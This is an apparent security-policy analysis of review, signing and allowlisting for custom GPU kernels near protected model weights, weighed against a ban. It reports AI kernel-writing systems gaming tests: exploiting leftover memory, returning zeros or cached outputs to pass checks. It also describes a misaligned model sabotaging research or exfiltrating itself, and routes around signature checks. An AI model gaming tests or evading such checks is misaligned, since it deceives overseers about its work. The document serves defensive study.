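Honeycomb's validator checks the finished binary, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. The validator has about 12,000 lines of code, compared with about two million in AMD's compiler tools. It applied the same rules to hand-written kernels as to the neural-network kernels in its tests, which came from vendor libraries or PyTorch. A lab with such a validator has little memory-safety reason to ban a kernel because of who wrote it.

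Checking binaries can create extra work even for compiled code. In one benchmark, the compiler replaced a subtraction with a shorter instruction that the validator could not interpret, so Mai and colleagues rewrote the source code to undo the optimization. On NVIDIA chips, a tool that reads PTX can check the output of Triton or XLA without trusting either, but a lab would still have to trust NVIDIA's software to translate the PTX correctly into machine code.

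## Running a review and allowlist pipeline

Automated checks cannot decide whether a kernel should handle weights at all, so a lab that allows custom kernels also needs people to review them and a system that blocks any kernel the reviewers haven't approved. Most of the software for this already exists. The main constraint is likely to be reviewers' time, because AI agents can write kernels much faster than people can read them.

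### From submission to revocation

A new kernel would pass through these stages. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Source code, a slow reference version and the permitted inputs | A fixed copy of the source | The source hides machine code |
| Build | The fixed source and a named compiler version | Binaries and their hashes | Two builds of the same source differ |
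| Numerical tests | Binaries, the reference and varied inputs | Measured errors and speed | The kernel exploits the test |
| Safety checks | Binaries and memory limits | A proof, or a list of accesses to check at run time | The checker has a bug or reaches no verdict |
| Human review | Source, test results and proofs | Approval for a stated use | Reviewers fall behind |
| Signing | Approved binaries | Signatures and allowlist entries | An attacker steals the signing key |
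| Launch | A signed binary and its inputs | A running kernel or a refusal | Code loads by a route that skips the check |
| Revocation | A report of a fault | A shorter allowlist | Old copies stay in use |

The stages before human review rarely need the real weights, so researchers could run those stages outside the enclave and fix most problems before a reviewer sees the kernel.

### Building from source

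Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, runs a public repository of custom kernels. Its *Secure your kernels* tells maintainers never to accept compiled files from a contributor, because a binary can be malicious even when the source beside it looks harmless. They should review every changed line as if an attacker had stolen the contributor's password, then build the kernel themselves in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps out stray software.

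If a build is reproducible, a second machine can compile the same source and get an identical file. An attacker would have to compromise both machines to tamper with the file undetected. Hugging Face is still working towards full reproducibility.

Source code can also hide a binary. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a paper on an NVIDIA benchmark, describes submissions that stored machine code as text and loaded it at run time to avoid source review. *CANN Bench* (2026), on a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, still relies on policy and manual review for opaque binaries. The signature check in the SL5 draft would block such hidden code, because it would be unsigned and the accelerator would not run it.

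### Kernels that cheat on tests

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote CUDA kernels, some of them apparently much faster than PyTorch's. An outside user then found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the test program that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, as Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 401*.

Sakana later measured how much such flaws affect reported speedups. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used benchmark. The average speedup over PyTorch fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times when they removed tasks with exploitable flaws. One of those tasks ended with a softmax over a single number, which always equals 1. The system's kernel filled in the 1 without calculating it and ran 124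 times as fast as PyTorch. Its output was correct, but the speedup would not carry over to a useful softmax.

Other kernels passed with wrong answers or without doing the work:

| What the kernel did | Why it passed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing to its output array | The array reused memory that still held the reference answer | Keep the reference answer in memory until the comparison ends |
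| Returned its input instead of applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero | No test input was negative | Test negative, large and tiny inputs too |
| Returned only zeros | The right answers were smaller than the permitted error | Scale the permitted error to the answers |
| Saved its first answer and returned it again | The timing test repeated the same inputs | Change the inputs and their addresses |

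Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists the leftover-memory exploit as common, and *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes the remedy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *KernelBench-Verified* that GPT-5.5 wrote the ReLU kernel, which appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports the all-zero outputs, which appeared even though nobody was training the model to score well on the test.

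Better tests catch many wrong kernels but not all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues added hidden tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, but one wrong kernel still passed. It matched its targets to rows instead of columns, but it averaged about a billion numbers, so with random inputs its result was almost the same as the correct one.

Reviewers can also easily compare a kernel's speed with the chip's physical limit. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 137 billion operations. An H100 needs at least 0.14 milliseconds to do these in 16-bit arithmetic, so a kernel that finishes sooner has skipped some of the work.

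The kernels in these examples came from AI systems trying to write fast code, or at least code that passed the tests. A saboteur's kernel could calculate every answer correctly and also copy weights elsewhere, so the lab would still need the memory checks described earlier.

### Automatic acceptance in Linux

The best-known precedent for accepting code automatically is eBPF, which lets people load small programs into the core of the Linux operating system. (Programmers also call this core a kernel, but it is unrelated to GPU kernels.) *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that each program must first pass a verifier. The verifier rejects jumps to invalid locations and code that can never run. According to the eBPF Foundation, it then follows the program's possible paths and tracks the type and range of every value.

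The protection depends on the verifier being correct. To save time, the verifier skips paths that seem equivalent to ones it has already checked. A bug in this step, CVE-2023-2163, let a malicious program make the verifier treat a nonzero value as zero and then access memory outside its limits. In a talk at Aalto University, Sisto (2025) listed affected versions going back to Linux 5.3, released in 2019, so the bug was present for more than three years.

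*Lessons from the buzz*, from the Linux Plumbers Conference, describes how Google found the bug with a tool that generates random programs and checks whether they write where they should. A lab could test its own kernel checker this way before relying on it.

A faulty verifier can also delay honest work. Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues note in *eBPF Misbehavior Detection* that bugs can make the verifier reject safe programs as well as accept unsafe ones. According to Trail of Bits' *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023), developers could only find out whether a program would pass by trying it on a running system. A lab could avoid that problem by giving researchers a copy of its checker to use outside the enclave.

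### AI reviewers

AI reviewers could take over much of the reading, but there is little evidence on how many bad kernels they miss.

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) describes KernelGuard, a system that screens entries to public kernel-writing contests. It combines fixed rules, a check against physical speed limits and an AI judge, and it turns the judge's most confident findings into new rules. Across three contests, the share of cheating entries fell from 3.45% to 0.37% after the organizers added KernelGuard. Some of that fall could be due to undetected cheating.

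Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two AI models inspect 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and beaten PyTorch.

| Flagged by | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Neither model | 405 |
| GPT-5.5 only | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 only | 8 |
| Both models | 6 |

Of the six kernels that both models flagged, four were real cheats and two were legitimate. The eight that only Claude flagged contained algebra mistakes too small for the tests to detect, so a lab that acted only when both models agreed would have missed them. If a person reviewed every kernel that either model flagged, they would review 48 instead of 453. But the team does not report checking the other 405 by hand, so the number of missed faults is unknown.

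False alarms could also take up much of the reviewers' time. In tests on a few dozen kernels, the AI verifiers that Lange and colleagues built were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. Suppose a verifier is right 80% of the time on both good and bad kernels, and 10 of 1,000 submissions are bad. It would flag 198 good kernels and 8 bad ones, and miss the other 2 bad ones.

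Newer models are probably more accurate, but an attacker could test a malicious kernel on the same public models and revise it until the models no longer flagged it. For protected weights, it would be safer to use AI review to direct human attention than to approve kernels.

### One source file, many binaries

People review source code, but one source file can produce hundreds of the binaries that chips run. Triton normally compiles a kernel when a program first calls it with particular number types and settings. Autotuning adds more binaries, because it compiles the kernel with several block sizes, times each version and keeps the fastest.

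Suppose an attention kernel supports four head sizes, two number types and three masks on two kinds of chip, and autotuning tries 12 block settings for each combination. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 12 = 576 binaries. If researchers do the tuning outside the enclave on random data and submit only the best setting for each combination, the total falls to 48.

The lab could also skip tuning for some kernels. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, trying 12 block settings on nine AI-written kernels improved performance by only 1.2% overall. Heavily optimized attention kernels may depend more on these settings.

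A public repository has to support many more systems than a lab that controls its own machines and can standardize on a few combinations of hardware and software. Hugging Face's *Kernel requirements* calls for separate builds for different PyTorch versions, CUDA versions, processors and operating systems, and its sample file lists eight GPU architectures.

There are at least three ways to approve the binaries:

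| What the lab approves | Work for each new variant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every binary | Build, test, review and sign it | Slow when input shapes change often |
| The source, with a trusted compiler | Compile it | A compromised compiler could affect every kernel |
| A family, meaning the source and a range of settings | Build, check and sign it automatically | Reviewers must choose a safe range |

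Approving a whole family of kernel versions at once seems to suit research best. A reviewer might approve an attention kernel for head sizes of 64 and 128 and sequences of up to 131,072 tokens. A signing service could then build any version in that range, run the automated checks on the binary and sign it if it passes. The accelerator would still check the signature on every binary, but the reviewer would read the source only once.

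The pipeline would need a modest amount of computing time. Lange and colleagues say compiling a CUDA kernel takes at least a minute. At one minute each, compiling all 576 versions would take 9.6 hours on one machine or 9 minutes on 64. A validator as fast as Honeycomb's would add about 17 seconds in total.

The permitted range of shapes matters because fast kernels often work only for particular ones. One of GPT-5.5's kernels had a loop fixed at 64 channels, which let the compiler keep the intermediate values in registers, and it ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Given more than 64 channels, it would have skipped the extra ones without raising an error. Both AI judges classified this as a cheat, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues accepted it as normal practice for a kernel with a known shape. A lab could accept it too, as long as the launch system rejected any other shape.

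### Enforcing signatures at launch

The software company Red Hat has built a working example for Triton. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) sets out the process:

1. Run the program at small scale, so that Triton compiles the kernels it needs.
2. Test the compiled kernels.
3. Copy them to a separate directory and sign them.
4. In production, load kernels from that directory and stop if a signature does not match.

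When the developers overwrote part of a signed kernel with random data, the program stopped with an error. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since signing, but not that the kernel was safe when it was signed.

The system cannot sign a kernel when Triton compiles it, because each group of compiled files includes a record of their locations. Moving the files changes that record and would invalidate the signature. A researcher who needs a new variant therefore has to repeat the whole process.

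There are also ways around the check. In Red Hat's example settings, Triton compiles an unsigned kernel whenever it can't find a signed one, so a lab would have to turn that option off. PyTorch and vLLM, a library for running language models, keep their own copies of compiled kernels, and loads from those copies skip the check. Red Hat's code also checks each file before a separate program loads it, so an attacker who controlled the host might swap the file between the check and the load. Checking signatures on the accelerator, as the SL5 draft requires, would close all three gaps.

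Hugging Face relies more on who published a kernel. By default, its software loads kernels only from trusted publishers, and the company decides case by case who may publish. It has also added signatures made with short-lived keys, so a stolen key is of little use after it expires. But according to Hugging Face's *🤗 Kernels* (2026), as of July 2026 the software did not check signatures when it loaded a kernel, so users had to run the check themselves.

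Hugging Face's keys come from Sigstore, an open-source signing project. *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a similar method for signing AI models. The method records every signature in a log, which helps a company notice if a rogue insider signs something in its name. A lab could keep a private log for the same purpose.

### Revoking a kernel

Faulty code can stay in use after a fix is published. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government database, describes a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that allowed a model's configuration file to make the library download and run code from an attacker's kernel repository. The attack worked even when users had left the library's setting for outside code switched off.

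Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* reports that the flaw was present for about six months before a fix in March 2026. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs. In July, researchers disclosed three flaws that bypassed the same kind of setting in another Hugging Face library, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.

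A lab controls its own machines, so it could update its allowlist much faster. But a kernel that has already loaded might keep running until the job restarts. An attacker might try to restore an old allowlist that still includes the bad kernel, so the accelerators should reject any list older than the latest one they have received.

Revoking a kernel could also halt a training run that depends on it, so the lab would need an approved substitute ready, such as a slower vendor kernel. It would also need records of which jobs had used the revoked kernel, to work out what an attacker could have reached.

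### How long the queue gets

Little's law relates the number of kernels in the pipeline to how long each one spends there:

kernels in the pipeline = arrivals per week × average weeks in the pipeline

If 20 kernels arrive each week and each takes two weeks, about 40 are in progress at any time, by Little's law. The law holds only if the queue is stable over the long run. If 40 arrive each week and reviewers can finish 30, the backlog grows by ten every week. After 12 weeks, 120 kernels are waiting and a new one waits four weeks. After a year, the backlog is 520 and the wait is more than 17 weeks.

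If each custom kernel review takes one person a working day, finishing 30 a week requires six full-time reviewers. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody appears to have published review times for custom kernels.

Delays build up even before arrivals exceed capacity, because submissions come in bursts and some reviews take longer than others. A standard queueing model treats the review team as a single server with random arrivals and review times. The average time in review is then 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). With capacity for 30 a week:

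| Arrivals per week | Average time in review | Kernels in review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Half a working day | 2 |
| 28 | 2.5 working days | 14 |
| 29 | 5 working days | 29 |
| 40 | Keeps growing | 10 more each week |

A single AI agent could overload this team. NVIDIA's AVO agent kept 40 versions of its attention kernel in seven days. The contests that KernelGuard screened received 182,798 entries in 32 days, or about 40,000 a week, though many were presumably drafts.

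Most drafts would not need human review, because an agent could test its 40 versions of a kernel away from the protected weights and submit only the best one. Approving families of kernels would reduce reviews further, because a kernel would not need another human review for each new input shape.

The lab could also let urgent repairs skip the queue. Even with a four-week backlog, a fix for an unstable training run could then get through review in a day or two, though every other kernel would wait slightly longer.

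## Comparing a ban with review

Reviewing kernels takes time, but a ban also slows research and stops some of it altogether. Most experiments do not need the weights of a model worth stealing. A lab that reviewed kernels only before they were used with protected weights would therefore probably lose much less research than under a full ban. The case for a ban is stronger when a model is finished and the lab only runs it.

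### Four policies

- **Full ban:** only vendor libraries and kernels from vetted compilers may run on protected weights. Researchers can try custom kernels on other models, but can never bring them across.
- **Language exemption:** kernels in an approved language may also run on protected weights, without review.
- **Universal review:** reviewers must approve every custom kernel before it runs on any model.
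- **Boundary review:** researchers run what they like on unprotected models, and reviewers inspect a kernel only when someone wants to use it on protected weights.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes something close to boundary review. It keeps lower-risk models outside the Weight Enclaves, on the part of the closed network where researchers can also try unreviewed code. This arrangement is intended particularly for AI-run research. A protected model could send a short experiment plan out of its enclave, and a less capable model outside could write the code and run the experiment. Sending only the plan also uses little of the enclave's limited outgoing bandwidth.

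Unreviewed code could still do harm outside the enclaves. The draft lists research and software among the assets a state might want, and the closed network is their main defence.

The table applies the four policies to each kind of custom code. The marks are judgments about the research that each policy affects most, and research that uses standard methods usually loses less. The table assumes that the full ban and the language exemption forbid callbacks, while both forms of review treat them like kernels.

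| | Full ban | Language exemption | Universal review | Boundary review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Blocked: new kinds of layer have no vendor kernel | Slower: some designs need lower-level code | Delayed: every draft waits | Little lost: only finished kernels wait |
| Expert routing | Slower: less fusion around the experts | Little lost: Triton and CuTe DSL can express fast kernels | Delayed: people must check what tools cannot | Delayed: finished kernels still need that check |
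| Low precision | Slower: new formats need slow simulation | Little lost: Triton can simulate them | Delayed: reviewers must also judge rounding | Delayed: finished kernels need the same judgment |
| Collectives | Delayed: new methods wait for the vendor | Slower: the languages offer only some network functions | Delayed: reviewers must decide where data may go | Delayed: the same decision, for fewer kernels |
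| Callbacks | Little lost: compiled steps can return most values | Little lost: for the same reason | Delayed: even a debugging print waits | Little lost: unrestricted on unprotected models |

The language exemption does well here because it lets in code that nobody has read.

### When review costs less time than a ban

Suppose a training run takes 90 days with vendor kernels and a custom kernel would cut that by 10%. The kernel saves nine days, so review costs less time than a ban if it delays the run by less than nine days. In general, review is faster when:

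delay to the run < share of time saved × length of the run

The delay can be much shorter than the review. If reviewers work while the lab is still preparing its data, the review may not delay the run at all. The lab could also start with the vendor kernel and switch after approval, in which case each day of review delays the run by only a tenth of a day.

| Length of review | Total if the run waits | Total if the run starts with the vendor kernel |
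|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 86 days | 81.5 days |
| 9 days | 90 days | 81.9 days |
| 30 days | 111 days | 84 days |
| Full ban | 90 days | 90 days |

The vendor kernel and the custom kernel would round numbers differently, so the lab would have to compare them on a saved step before switching. The lab also could not start early with a design that has no usable vendor kernel, but a full ban would rule out that design anyway.

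Some kernels will fail review. If the run doesn't start until the review ends, and the kernel has an even chance of passing, the expected saving is 4.5 days, so the break-even delay falls to 4.5 days. If the run has already started with the vendor kernel, a rejected kernel takes up reviewers' time but doesn't delay training.

Review is less worthwhile for small experiments on protected weights, such as short fine-tuning tests. A kernel that shortens a two-day experiment by 10% saves less than five hours. If approval takes three days, researchers would have to use the kernel in 15 such experiments, one after another, to make up for the wait. But if an experiment takes two days with the kernel and ten without it, the first use saves more time than the three-day wait takes. Universal review would impose the same wait on unprotected models, where neither a full ban nor boundary review would interfere.

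Delays are most expensive when a fault stops a large run. Denain and Wu (2026) assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. At that price, leaving 10,000 GPUs idle for a day costs $360,000 to $720,000.

Suppose a rounding error in one attention layer halts the 90-day run on day 60. The lab could run that layer in slow, unfused form. Based on the tests on a 450-million-parameter model described earlier, this would make each step about 9% longer and add 2.7 days to the remaining 30. If reviewers approved a repaired kernel after two days, the lab would use the slow form only until then and lose about four hours. If the fault were in every layer, the slow form would make each step 3.2 times as long. Finishing the run that way would add 66 days, while stopping the whole cluster for a two-day review would add two. Under a full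 ban, the lab would have to keep using the slow form until the vendor released a fix.

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, had a similar emergency with a 32-billion-parameter model. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that persistent loss spikes began around step 70,000. The team limited the size of gradients and weight updates and skipped suspicious steps, but by step 80,000 the spikes were unavoidable. The team then rebuilt the optimizer's state and tried a different optimizer, which helped only briefly. Finally, it changed the model to normalize queries and keys before computing attention scores. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps, and the spikes disappeared.

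A full ban would have allowed all of these changes, because standard operations can express them. But most of them alter the compiled program, so under any of the four policies, each attempted fix could leave the cluster waiting for a person to approve it unless the lab signed compiler output automatically.

### How much research needs protected weights

Final training runs use a small part of the computing that goes into developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The figures were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, including models that were never released.

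Some of that remainder would have to stay inside an enclave. Some experiments start from a company's best model, and interpretability research on that model needs its weights. Generating synthetic data may need them too, although it repeats the same computation and so requires few new kernels.

Published research suggests that many ideas begin on a small scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and about half needed no more total computation than training GPT-2. The original FlashAttention experiments used hardware with less peak speed than three H100s.

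Nine of the 36 needed almost no training, because they produce the same mathematical result using less time or memory. Researchers can test such a change by running a few steps on many chips, and they could usually use random weights, which nobody would want to steal. Expert routing is an exception, because an untrained router distributes tokens differently from a trained one. For those tests, a lab could record how many tokens each expert received in the real model and send only the counts out of the enclave.

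Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale. They also come from open models. The computation used to develop new ideas has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median innovation that needs training would take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s by 2028. That is 10 to 100 times less computation than frontier models used in 2025, but a lab would need a substantial second cluster outside its enclaves. The time that boundary review saves researchers depends partly on having those extra chips.

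### Which results carry over from small models

Separating research from protected weights works only if experiments on small models lead to the right conclusions, which they do for many design choices. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that loss follows predictable scaling laws in models as small as four million parameters. The pattern was easy to miss because small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The team could estimate the law reliably with 256 combinations of settings at each model size, but not with 16.

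The team then tested whether a transformer should normalize numbers before or after each layer's main calculation, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Using models of up to 134 million parameters, it reached the accepted answer, which is to normalize before, with about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. But under one way of extending the curves, normalizing after appeared to do better at large enough sizes. Small errors grow with extrapolation, so Lourie and colleagues recommend trusting comparisons near the tested sizes.

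Long forecasts can still succeed. Before training a 25-billion-parameter model, Marin's team registered a prediction that came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 1/300 of the run's compute, as *About Delphi* describes. *K2-Horizon* reports on four models of 3.7 to 36 billion parameters trained on the same data. Their loss curves nearly matched when each was divided by its final value.

Small models can also help in choosing training data for large ones, up to a point. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changing the data had similar effects on a large model and on models up to 175 times smaller, but that models 370 times smaller predicted those effects poorly.

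Small tests are worse at showing how much the most important ideas will help. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team extrapolated that it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of the largest models of 2017. Most other changes they tested gave roughly the same gain at every size.

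By their estimate, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A lab running a small test would have noticed the transformer's advantage but underestimated it. With a slow kernel, it might have seen no advantage at all. This is a reason to exempt small experiments from review and from restrictions on kernels.

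Stability is harder to predict. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model was unstable, even though it reused a recipe that had been stable at 8 billion and an earlier 70-billion-parameter trial had also been stable. K2-Horizon's largest model needed far more rollbacks than most of the smaller ones, though its training data also differed. Large runs can still be stable. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models that finished training without a loss spike, the largest after 17 trillion tokens.

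Researchers can reproduce some late failures with little computation by training a small model for unusually long. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues did this with 404-million-parameter models, using about 12 times as much data as is normally optimal for models of that size. At a high learning rate, the loss looked healthy for most of the run, then rose and did not recover. A lab could test a new kernel this way before submitting it for review.

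No set of small tests can prove that a result will hold at full scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that researchers have to confirm it with larger runs. Some kernels will therefore have to run on protected weights before anyone knows whether they work there, which boundary review allows and a full ban does not.

### What each policy leaves to trust

Every custom kernel adds code that could be malicious, and reviewers will miss some attacks. If they caught 95% of malicious kernels, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, the first one caught should start an investigation, so a single well-hidden attempt is a greater danger than many repeated attempts.

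A protected model that wrote kernels for its own enclave would have an opportunity to sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model might do either, and they treat this as a kind of insider threat. Another copy of the same model reviewing the code might share the same fault. The current draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI, so a lab would have to decide for itself who may write and review such kernels.

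A full ban removes these risks from the lab's own code, but the lab would still have to trust a lot of vendor and compiler code. A state that compromised a popular library could reach many labs at once. Under the ban, someone could also still leak weights by combining approved operations.

A rule that hinders research also gives staff a reason to look for ways around it. A team that could save nine days on a large cluster would probably ask for an exception, and managers under deadline pressure might grant it with less scrutiny than in an ordinary review. The lab might also be slow to classify a new model as protected, since the SL5 draft leaves that decision to it. There is no direct evidence on how often either would happen, but both would weaken the ban where it hinders research the most.

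### The case for banning custom kernels from a finished model

A full ban makes the most sense for a model that has finished training. Running the model repeats a limited set of computations, and nobody needs to test new layers or repair a failing training step, so the ban would block little research on the model itself. Reviewers also wouldn't have to judge kernels that handle some of the lab's most valuable weights.

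The main cost of a ban would be money. If vendor kernels processed 10% fewer tokens per second than custom ones, the lab would need 11% more chips to do the same work in the same time. The gap could be larger for a mixture-of-experts model, where fused kernels save more time.

This case may become common. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as labs approach fully automated AI research, frontier models will increasingly be worth more for research inside the lab than for serving customers. Such a model could run on a fixed set of kernels while the experiments it designs run elsewhere. But the lab could get similar protection by reviewing a small set of custom kernels once and then freezing the allowlist. The lab would keep the faster kernels, and reviewers could spend weeks on each one.

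A ban has a clearer advantage when a lab has no reviewers it can trust, for instance because it suspects an insider on the review team. A ban is also quicker to introduce. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach this level of security within six months of deciding to do so, and a lab without a working review pipeline could ban custom kernels while it builds one. If the lab trained its next model under the ban during that time, the full research cost would apply to that run.
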